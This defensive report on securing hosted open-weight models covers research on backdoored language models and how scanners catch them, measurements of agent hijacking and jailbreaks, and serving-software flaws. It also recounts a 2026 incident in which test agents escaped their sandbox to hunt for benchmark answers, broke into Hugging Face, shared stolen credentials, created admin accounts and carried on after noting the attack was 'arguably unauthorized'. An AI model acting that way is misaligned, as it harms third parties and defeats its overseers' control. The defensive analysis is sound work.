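These experiments do not show that anyone could poison K3.1 Pro this way. K3.1 Pro is more than 200 times larger than the largest model in the study. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor in some of the experiments, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. These doubts apply mainly to outsiders who plant text on the web, because a dishonest developer controls every stage of training and could add the backdoor at the end.

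### Looking for a hidden trigger

Unlike customers of closed services, hosts of open-weight models can examine the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses this access. Poisoned models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then looks for fragments that act like triggers by changing the model's output probabilities and internal activity in characteristic ways. The person running the scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behavior in advance.

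*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, recovering a working trigger in most but not all. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

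Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. False alarms matter because, as AI News points out, the scanner can't repair a model, so a host that gets an alarm has little choice but to discard the model.

The scanner also depends on the model's output revealing its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with another model, made that text stand out.

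Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find triggers without running the model. A calculation on the weights identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than half a billion weights each. It failed on eight models with backdoors designed to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

Determined attackers are a problem for backdoor detectors in general. Yan, Mo and colleagues found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that existing detectors did much worse when the attacker trained the model on poisoned data either more or less intensively than usual. An attacker could try different training settings until the known detectors find nothing.

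A host could instead monitor the running model for signs that a backdoor is activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors, applied to a model's internal activity, almost perfectly separated normal behavior from imminent misbehavior. A host controls the serving software, so it could run such a detector on live traffic. But the researchers knew their models contained backdoors, and nobody knows how well the detectors would work on a backdoor planted by a competent adversary.

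For now, a host should treat an alarm from a scanner as a good reason to investigate, and a clean result on a trillion-weight model as weak evidence that the model is safe.

### What governments have measured in Chinese models

Much of the worry about backdoors concerns Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones. The best public evidence on their security comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models. It tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to follow the malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details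 in a simulated environment. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service. The results therefore apply directly to the weights a host would download.

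CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) was more favorable. For each scenario, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US ones. Vulnerability to hijacking is evidently not a fixed trait of Chinese models. However, GLM-5.2 helped with all ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop a software exploit.

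CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as a self-hosting enterprise might run it. This fairly compares the products as delivered, but some of the difference in results may come from the filters, which a host can add to GLM-5.2.

In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack.

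All these results are measured weaknesses that any outsider could exploit. A backdoor is different because only someone who knows the trigger can use it reliably. CAISI's summary of its DeepSeek findings does not mention a backdoor. Current tests detect triggers poorly, so the House committees are right that Chinese models' behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". But this is equally true of models from other countries, and it is not evidence that any particular model has a backdoor.

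Some backdoor-like behavior is hard to classify because, as Microsoft points out, either tampering or an innocent failure can produce it. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in a neutral test, and 27% of the time when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this trigger-like pattern was more likely an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The host has reason to care either way, since its customers would get the vulnerable code.

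### Testing the copy that will run

Most hosts modify a model before running it. They compress it by storing each weight less precisely, or convert it for different software. Either change produces a new file with a new hash, which the developer's signature doesn't cover unless the developer also made and signed that version.

Compression can also change a model's behavior. Rounding shifts every calculation slightly, which can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer. An attacker can exploit this. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built models that behaved normally at full precision and maliciously once compressed. A host that tests only the original and then serves a compressed copy would miss the malicious behavior.

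CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version itself. CAISI checked that neither the compression nor its own setup had damaged the model by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Hosts can repeat this check with little effort, but matching scores only show that the model is still as capable. Hosts have to test refusals and resistance to hijacking separately, on the exact copy they will serve.

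Test results also depend on settings. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A host should therefore test with the instructions, filters and serving software it will use in production. It should also test in its customers' languages, because a model can behave differently in each. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

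Government reports can't replace these tests, partly because they may not cover what a host needs to know. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, covers only hacking. But hosts whose customers run agents can use a finding from CAISI's competition to shorten their testing. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true, so a small set of attacks that beat strong models makes a better test than a long list of old ones.

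The approval record should list the repository and revision, the hashes, the code version, the compression method, the test results and the person who approved the model. If someone later discovers a tampered upload, the host can check in minutes whether it runs that file. Any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, should reopen the approval, because fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals.

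### Who requires these checks

Most of these steps are recommendations. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the guide from NSA, CISA and their partners, covers much of the procedure. The agencies advise organizations to use hashes and signatures to confirm where a model came from, inspect it in a secure area before using it, and scan it for malicious code.

Cooley's checklist and the House committees' recommendations, including the set called "Know What Is Running", are not binding either. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a host that loaded a malicious file and lost its customers' prompts might have to explain why its security was adequate. But the regulation doesn't mention model files, and it leaves the host to decide which checks are appropriate.

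Customers can get firmer promises by contract. A bank that buys access to K3.1 Pro could require the host to state the hash and compression of the copy it serves and to give notice before replacing it. The bank would still have to trust the host's statement or pay for an audit, because it can't calculate the hash of a model it reaches only through an interface.

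## Securing the servers, credentials and tools around the model

A host that has loaded the right weights still has to protect the servers, credentials and tools around them. Suppose an insurer sends a claim file to a managed inference service that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro and asks the model to summarize the claim and look up the policy. The table shows how this request moves through the host's system. Accelerators are the specialized processors, such as Nvidia's B200, that do the model's calculations.

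| Stage | What happens there | Main failure | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives the request and passes it on | Outsiders reach the model server directly | Let the model server accept connections only from the gateway |
| Authentication | Checks the customer's key | A thief uses a stolen key | Short-lived keys with narrow permissions and a spending limit |
| Scheduler | Groups requests from several customers | One customer's requests slow or crash the service for all | Limits per customer; separate servers |
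| Inference server | Turns the input into tokens and runs the model | A crafted file takes over the server | Fast patching; few permissions and no open internet access |
| Accelerator memory | Holds the weights and the calculations for each request | One customer learns what another has sent | Separate caches; clearing memory between customers |
| Tool calls | Other software carries out actions the model asks for | Text hidden in the claim file misdirects the model | Narrow permissions, network rules and human approval |
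| Reply | Goes back to the insurer | The reply reaches the wrong customer | Tie each reply to the account that sent the request |

### Flaws in the serving software

Many hosts use vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* puts vLLM's downloads at more than 3 million a month, so one flaw can affect many hosts at once.

CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in the model-serving software vLLM, became public on February 2, 2026. Orca Security lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10, because an attacker without an account could take over a server by sending it a link to a crafted video. The attack combined two errors. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, vLLM's error message for an invalid image revealed where the program kept data in memory. This cut the number of locations an attacker might have to try from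 4 billion to about eight. A second error, in video-decoding software that vLLM relies on, then let the attacker run code.

Red Hat, which sells several products that include vLLM, rated the flaw critical. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote, but a detailed explanation of the flaw was already public. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.14.1. A host whose customers send only text can also reduce this kind of risk by turning off image and video inputs.

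Three other vLLM flaws undermined the checks that a host makes before loading a model. Two involved the setting that forbids vLLM to run code supplied with a model. *CVE-2026-22807*, from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, describes how versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0 could run such code at startup without checking the setting. Red Hat describes a second flaw, in which vLLM's own files allowed such code for two families of models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, even if the operator had explicitly forbidden it. NVD (2026) recorded the third flaw in June 2026. Running Python in its optimized mode removed a security check, so a malicious model could run code on the server.

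Turning off remote code would not have been enough to protect a host in the first two cases. This is a good reason to load a new model on an isolated machine first, even when all the settings look right.

Hosts also have to update often. vLLM went from version 0.14.1 in February to 0.22.0 by late June, and a host that froze its software in February would have missed the last of these fixes. But an update can change how the model behaves, so each one requires repeating at least some of the tests from the approval process. The deployment guidance from NSA, CISA and their partners recommends regular patching, but a customer who wants critical flaws fixed within, say, three days has to get that deadline written into the contract.

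Patching doesn't help against flaws that nobody has reported yet, so the host should assume that an attacker will eventually take over an inference server, and limit what the attacker could reach from it. The server needs the weights and the current requests, but rarely the billing database, other customers' fine-tunes or an administrator's credentials.

### Servers open to the internet

Attackers can use a model without exploiting a software flaw if the owner has left the server open. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, by default accepts requests only from that computer and requires no password. If the owner opens it to the network without adding a login, anyone who can reach it can use the model.

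SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint search for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, and the hosts were on both cloud and home networks (The Hacker News, 2026).

Far fewer servers were probably open on any given day, because owners turn machines off and a home computer whose internet address changes may be counted more than once. SentinelLABS also identified a persistent core of 23,000 hosts that produced most of the 7.23 million observations. That smaller count is perhaps a better guide to how many servers stay open.

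Few of these machines were probably running a frontier-scale model, which needs far more fast memory than an ordinary computer has. The survey mostly covers small models and does not show how many large ones are open to strangers. But on nearly half of the hosts, the model could call tools, so a stranger could use it to run code or access other systems as well as to get free answers.

Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier single-day count, mentioned only anecdotal cases of misuse. By January 2026 there was better evidence from the security company Pillar Security, which reported that a group was searching for open model servers and reselling access to them. Pillar also reported that its decoy servers had recorded about 35,000 attack sessions.

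Servers that accept connections without a login are one of the easiest problems for a host to fix. It can scan its own addresses from outside, as Censys does, and close off any server it finds open. Large companies have more trouble with servers that a team set up for a trial and forgot, because nobody thinks to include them in the scan.

### Stolen keys

A login does not stop someone who has a valid key. Customers leave keys in public code, in shared notebooks and on poorly secured machines. The security company Sysdig named the use of stolen keys "LLMjacking" in 2024 and estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day.

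Stolen credentials may lead to worse harms than financial loss. In January 2025, Microsoft made public a lawsuit against a group that had collected exposed customer credentials for AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft, the group resold access along with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. These were closed-weight models, but a stolen key to a hosted Kimi model works the same way.

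Attackers who get deep into a company's systems can take more powerful credentials. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a 2026 intrusion in which an attacker's AI agents obtained master keys to the victim's cloud AI infrastructure. The attacker did not need any previously unknown flaw. The agents also left the victim an 80-page audit of its security.

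Hosts can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each key an expiry date, a list of permitted models and a spending cap. At DeepInfra's price of $9.50 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a cap of $500 a day stops a thief after about 53 million output tokens a day. The cap will occasionally stop a legitimate customer too, so hosts tend to set it high or let the customer set it. Keys that allow changes to the service, such as replacing a model or turning off a filter, should be separate from keys that only allow users to send prompts.

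### Keeping customers apart

A managed inference service keeps its prices low by having customers share machines. The scheduler runs requests from many customers together through the same copy of the weights, and only software keeps the requests separate. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a vLLM flaw that allowed one client to crash the service for every other client until the affected part restarted. Software errors can also expose one customer's data to another. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

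Shared caches can leak information even when the software works as intended. A server can save its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the second reply starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, an attacker can send the likely opening of a confidential document and time the reply. A fast start suggests that someone else has recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial services for these time differences and found that seven, including OpenAI's, shared caches among customers. A host can prevent this leak by giving each customer a separate cache, which vLLM supports. The server then has to repeat calculations for text that several customers send, but there are very few of these when customers' prompts have little text in common.

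Accelerators can also retain data from earlier programs. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits showed that some processors from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear part of their memory between programs, and used the leftover data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. It did not find the problem in the Nvidia processors it tested. Customers with very sensitive data can rent dedicated machines, but a model the size of K3.1 Pro needs at least a full server of the most expensive processors.

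Hosts also need to keep customers' fine-tuned models separate. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of changes that the server applies to the shared model when a customer sends a request. Dozens of companies can use one copy of Kimi, each with its own adapter. If the server picks the adapter by name alone, a customer who guesses a competitor's adapter name could use a model trained on the competitor's files. The host has to check on every request that the adapter belongs to the customer's account, and must not reuse cached calculations from one adapter for another.

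Confidential computing can hide a customer's prompts from the company that owns the machine. In a process called attestation, the processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the customer checks that statement before sending any data. Confidential computing doesn't protect the prompts from flaws in vLLM, because vLLM runs inside the protected area with them.

The protection is also limited against the machine's owner. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys used for Intel's signed statements and showed that this also undermined Nvidia's version of confidential computing. On an AMD processor, they extracted other secret keys from inside the protected area. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the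 infrastructure provider always has and an outsider rarely does. Confidential computing still helps against a curious employee or a remote intruder, but much less against a provider determined to read its customers' data.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the repository where most hosts download their models. The agents ran on OpenAI models that the company was testing.

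The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that the models had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and searched for them.

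According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. They used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers between July 11 and 13. They took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

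Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, was the first public account of the intrusion. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent used. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own network until July 19. It linked that activity to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on July 21.

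On July 27, Hugging Face published a follow-up, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models.

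The effort didn't even help the agents cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of them already had the answer they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't do.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what can run on its servers. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so the company also changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. Tailscale, whose network software Hugging Face used, acknowledged that the agent had used a stolen Tailscale key. It said safer defaults, network logs and workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With workload identity federation, a machine proves its identity each time it needs access, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

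#### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with leading models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model processed more than 17,000 events in hours, work that Hugging Face said would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

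Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, other companies choose and vet a model they can run themselves. It also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped with all ten exploit-writing tasks. This is consistent with both points, because a model that helps with such tasks can be used by attackers as well as investigators.

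OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the real obstacle was verification, because the commercial services could have analyzed the logs but had no way to confirm that the request came from the victim. OpenMined, a nonprofit, promotes its own technology as the solution. A simpler solution already partly existed. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted security teams broader access to its models. Such a program helps only teams that join before they need it. A managed inference service could offer something similar for open-weight models.

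#### Repositories and hosts as targets

The agents got in through the part of Hugging Face that automatically processes datasets uploaded by users. Hosts have similar systems, such as fine-tuning services that open customers' training files and inference servers that open their images and documents. These systems should run on machines with no credentials worth stealing, because the host can't know in advance which file is malicious.

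Attackers can also reach hosts through a model repository. The agents wanted test answers, but an attacker with the same access might have tried to replace a popular model, and hosts that downloaded it would have installed the altered version themselves. Stolen user credentials could be enough to replace a model if they belonged to its developer. Comparing hashes from two sources would reveal the change.

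This attack was not typical, because the main model was among the most capable in existence and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The agents launched much of the attack from an application that a customer had left open on Modal, a cloud platform for AI. Encouragingly for hosts, the agents took over only that customer's part of the system, and Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

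### Limits on agents

A language model only produces text. When Kimi works as an agent, separate software reads this text and carries out the actions in it, such as running a program or sending an email. This software is the best place for limits because it can block an action no matter what the model outputs. Customers of a plain inference service usually run this software themselves, but a host that offers built-in tools, such as code execution, has to set the limits itself.

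Hosts can't rely on a model's own judgment to keep their systems secure. In CAISI's competition, outsiders were able to hijack every model tested. In the July incident, agents that nobody had hijacked went on with an attack on Hugging Face after one of them wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Open-weight models don't come with such a setup, so hosts have to build their own.

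The first limit is least privilege, which means giving the agent access only to what the task requires. The insurer's agent needs to read one policy, so it should get a temporary credential for that policy, not a login to the whole database. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login to the internal software service. The agents used it to leave each other messages, and agents that were supposed to work alone shared stolen credentials and divided up the work.

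Network rules should block every outside destination except those on a short list. OpenAI had such rules, but one permitted service could reach the internet, so the agents could reach it through that service. A host therefore has to consider what each permitted service can connect to. OpenAI has since added a second, independent layer of network controls and made it harder for a program to change its own restrictions.

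Human approval works only for a small number of actions. The agents in the Hugging Face case averaged more than 160 recorded actions an hour, and anyone asked to approve all of them would soon stop reading. It makes more sense to ask for approval before the agent spends money, deletes data, changes permissions or sends files outside the company. The person approving should see the exact command or message, because the agent's description of it may be wrong.

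Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent and know when to stop it. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the internal service in unintended ways. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it improved this monitoring with hindsight.

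Shutting down the model may not end the incident, because an agent can leave programs running on other machines or create accounts that still work afterward. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made. A host's stop procedure should therefore also revoke every credential the agent could have used and search for anything it created.

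## Admitting customers, detecting misuse and keeping logs

A host with perfectly secure servers can still sell Kimi K3.1 Pro access to someone who uses it to write ransomware. Managed inference services have the best chance of preventing this, because they deal directly with the customer and process every prompt as readable text. An infrastructure provider normally knows only who pays for the machines and how heavily they are used.

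### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI make more sense if they get stricter as the potential for harm grows. Banks have to verify every customer's identity, but an inference service that required a passport to answer questions costing a fraction of a cent would lose most of its business. A host might accept an email address and a payment card for small volumes of chat. Before raising a customer's limits or letting it run agents with the host's own tools, the host could ask for a company registration and a named contact. It could reserve weaker filters for customers who prove their identity and explain their work, such as a security team that must analyze real attack code.

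Existing usage tiers mostly reflect how much a customer has paid. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS documented in May 2026. OpenAI raises a customer's limits each time its total payments pass $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its fourth. A criminal group can easily spend $1,000, so these tiers reveal little about who the customer is. Anthropic also collects identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances, but Ansari calls the usual practice "authenticated account identity" and distinguishes it from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A host can therefore trace a request to an account but may not know who is behind it.

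Customers can get around identity checks by opening several accounts, stealing an API key or buying from a reseller. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to top US models in China. To the host, a reseller may look like one ordinary, busy customer. The host can require resellers to check their own customers and attach a separate identifier to each one's requests, which would let the host block one user without blocking the rest. But the host has to trust resellers to do this honestly.

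Identity checks also create new data to steal. Geudens (2026) makes this objection in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, after an attacker stole the personal data of about 1.2 million people in 82 Belgian municipalities through a single contractor's server. The contractor served recycling centers, so the breach was not a KYC failure, but passport scans would be a much better target. A host can have a specialist company check the document, and itself store only the result, the date and a reference number.

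### Rules, filters and limits

A host's acceptable-use terms list what customers may not do and give the host a contractual right to cut them off. Moonshot's terms of service bind Moonshot's own customers, so DeepInfra needs its own terms even though it sells the same model. According to Ansari, Anthropic's usage policy escalates from throttling a customer's access to suspending and finally terminating it. Companies that host open-weight models can adopt the same steps without the developer's help.

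Hosts find violations with classifiers, which are usually smaller models that score text for signs of misuse. An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model runs. An output classifier checks the reply, and can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked harmless. If the service sends its reply word by word, the host has to either delay the text or accept that the customer may see the beginning of a reply that the classifier later blocks.

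Hosts can download classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma instead of building their own. These run as separate programs, so they keep working even if someone has trained the refusals out of the main model.

The four companies in Ansari's survey handle filtering differently. AWS sells a filter called Guardrails that customers configure. Google lets customers set the threshold for four kinds of harm, but does not let them switch off its filter for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers call themselves, and Anthropic runs its own filters on its servers. A customer who wants to misuse a model will not turn on an optional filter, so optional filters mainly help honest businesses control what their own users do.

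Rate limits work best against misuse that needs volume, and no practical limit would stop someone who needs only one good answer about a pathogen. A limit of 50 requests a minute still allows 72,000 a day, which is enough for a phishing campaign, so a host needs daily limits as well.

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. AWS revised its service terms in June 2026 to specify that it may review such material before reporting it, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. For most other misuse, such as a customer asking for malware, the host usually must decide for itself whether to call the police.

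### Why most alerts are false

Serious misuse is hard to detect, even with a good classifier, because it is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and 10 of them are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 harmful requests, along with about 10,000 harmless ones.

The service can pass these alerts to a second classifier. If the second classifier errs independently of the first, also catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, and lets through only 1% of the false alerts, a much larger share of the remaining alerts will be for harmful requests.

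| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first classifier | 9 of 10 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After both classifiers | About 8 of 10 | About 100 | 1 in 13 |

At five minutes per alert, reviewing the first classifier's output would take more than 800 hours a day, or about 100 full-time reviewers. Adding the second classifier cuts this to 9 hours a day but results in one more missed request. The second classifier can be large and slow because it reads only one request in a thousand.

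The 0.1% error rate is demanding but realistic. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that input and output classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At 10 million requests a day, that would be about 38,000 extra refusals.

Independence is harder to achieve because two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging every nurse who asks about overdoses. If the second classifier let through 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, reviewers would face 2,000 a day. A second stage is more likely to be independent if it uses different information, such as the rest of the conversation or the customer's history.

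The host should base its response on how likely an alert is to be right. Blocking a single reply when the first classifier raises an alert wrongly stops one honest request in a thousand, which many customers will tolerate. Suspending accounts on the same evidence would cut off thousands of innocent customers a day. A person should read the conversation before the host suspends an account, and especially before it reports a customer to the police.

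Counting alerts by customer also helps, because an attacker rarely stops after one request. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a day should trigger about one false alert. If false alerts were random, that customer would get five or more on only about one day in 270, so five in a day would be a decent reason to look more closely. In practice, false alerts are concentrated among customers such as poison control centers and malware analysts, who will trigger the classifier constantly, so the host needs to know its customers well enough to recognize them. The host must keep a count of earlier alerts, but it doesn't have to keep the text of the requests.

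### What a log should contain

An investigator needs to work out who did what, with which model, and how the host responded. A useful log therefore records the following for each request:

- the time, the account, the key and the network address
- an identifier for the end user, if the customer resells the service
- the exact version of the model and any adapter
- the number of tokens and any tool calls
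- which filters ran, what they found and what the host did about it

All four vendors in Ansari's survey already count tokens for each request, because they need the numbers for billing. The text of prompts and replies is much more sensitive, so a host that keeps it should store it separately, with its own encryption keys and an earlier deletion date.

Few employees need to read customers' conversations. A misuse reviewer should be able to open the conversation behind an alert but not browse other customers' conversations, and the system should record every time someone opens one. Engineers can do most of their work with token counts and error messages. The model's developer normally doesn't need to see any conversations. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own staff do the reviewing even for models that require human review, according to the Bedrock documentation page *Data retention*.

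Companies commonly limit storage of the text itself to 30 days. AWS keeps it for up to 30 days for models that require human review, and OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's standard period is 90 days, with 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, but doesn't set a number of days.

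The July intrusion into Hugging Face suggests that keeping logs for a week would not be long enough. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion 23 days after the first security alert about them. In a similar incident, a host that deleted its logs after seven days would by then have none from the beginning. Records without text carry less risk, and a host could reasonably keep them for a year.

### The dispute over keeping prompts

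Keeping the text of conversations can help a host detect misuse, because a filter checks too little text at once. An attacker can divide a break-in into dozens of small programming tasks, each of which looks like ordinary work. A host that has stored the conversations can connect these tasks, and can search for earlier uses of a method it has just learned about. Stored text also protects honest customers, because someone whose account the host has wrongly suspended can hardly appeal if neither side can show what the prompts contained.

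But text that a host keeps may leak. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. Someone did try, so either an outsider had broken in or an insider had misused the data. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many hosts, then disconnected three providers. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, warns that newer cloud companies specializing in AI may lack the mature security operations of the largest clouds. Many of the cheapest hosts of open-weight models are among these newer companies.

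Courts can also demand whatever a host has kept. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not apply to business customers with zero data retention. A law firm or hospital may reasonably conclude that its prompts are safe only if the host doesn't log them.

Ansari worries more generally that monitoring individual prompts is closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is still unsettled how much of this monitoring privacy laws allow.

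But zero data retention doesn't remove every copy. DeepInfra's *Data Sovereignty AI* (2026) lists the places where confidential text can end up, including the customer's own debugging logs, which may hold full prompts for months and may be stored with a third company. DeepInfra sells zero data retention, so it has an interest in blaming the customer's systems, but the warning is sound, because a customer that logs every prompt itself moves the risk to those logs without reducing it.

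### Between full logs and none

A host can choose to store only the text that its filters flag. In the example above, it would store about 10,000 of each day's 10 million requests, or 108 if it waited for the second classifier. An intruder could then steal far less, but the host could not later review the harmful requests that its filters missed.

Hosts can also set different retention rules for different models. Bedrock has a setting that prevents AWS from storing any text, but a customer who uses it cannot call Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, because Anthropic requires human review for both. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such requirement, and AWS does not retain its text even if the customer's settings allow it. Customers with a good reason can apply for an exception, which AWS considers separately for each account and model. OpenAI similarly requires approval before it removes a customer's text from its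 abuse-monitoring logs.

This seems a sensible compromise, since most customers keep their privacy and the most capable models get closer attention. But it works only if the developer can refuse to supply the model. Nobody can impose that condition on all the hosts of Kimi K3, so each host would have to decide that the model is capable enough to justify keeping logs, and then risk losing customers to a competitor that keeps none.

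Another option is to leave the text with the customer. Google can write a log of requests and replies to a database the customer owns. This works well if the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen key, but it is useless if the customer is the attacker, because they can delete the log.

Private inference uses confidential computing to hide prompts from the host. The machine produces a signed certificate of the code it is running, which customers and outside auditors can compare with the published source code. In principle, a host could run a misuse classifier inside the protected machine and let out only alerts, so that nobody at the host reads harmless prompts. Customers would have to accept that the published code includes the classifier.

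Ansari estimated in September that inference services could offer this kind of certificate widely within two or three years. Some smaller hosts already do, and Miller reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November. But a host that advertises private inference can evidently still have a leak. One of the three providers that OpenRouter apparently disconnected was Phala, which offers only private inference, though three providers are too few to judge the technology by.

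### How services that sell Kimi K3 compare

Large clouds and specialist services offer Kimi K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, on quite different terms. Amazon Bedrock added K3 on September 21, 2026, according to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a short report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026). The table compares Bedrock with Microsoft Foundry (where Fireworks runs the model), DeepInfra and Together AI.

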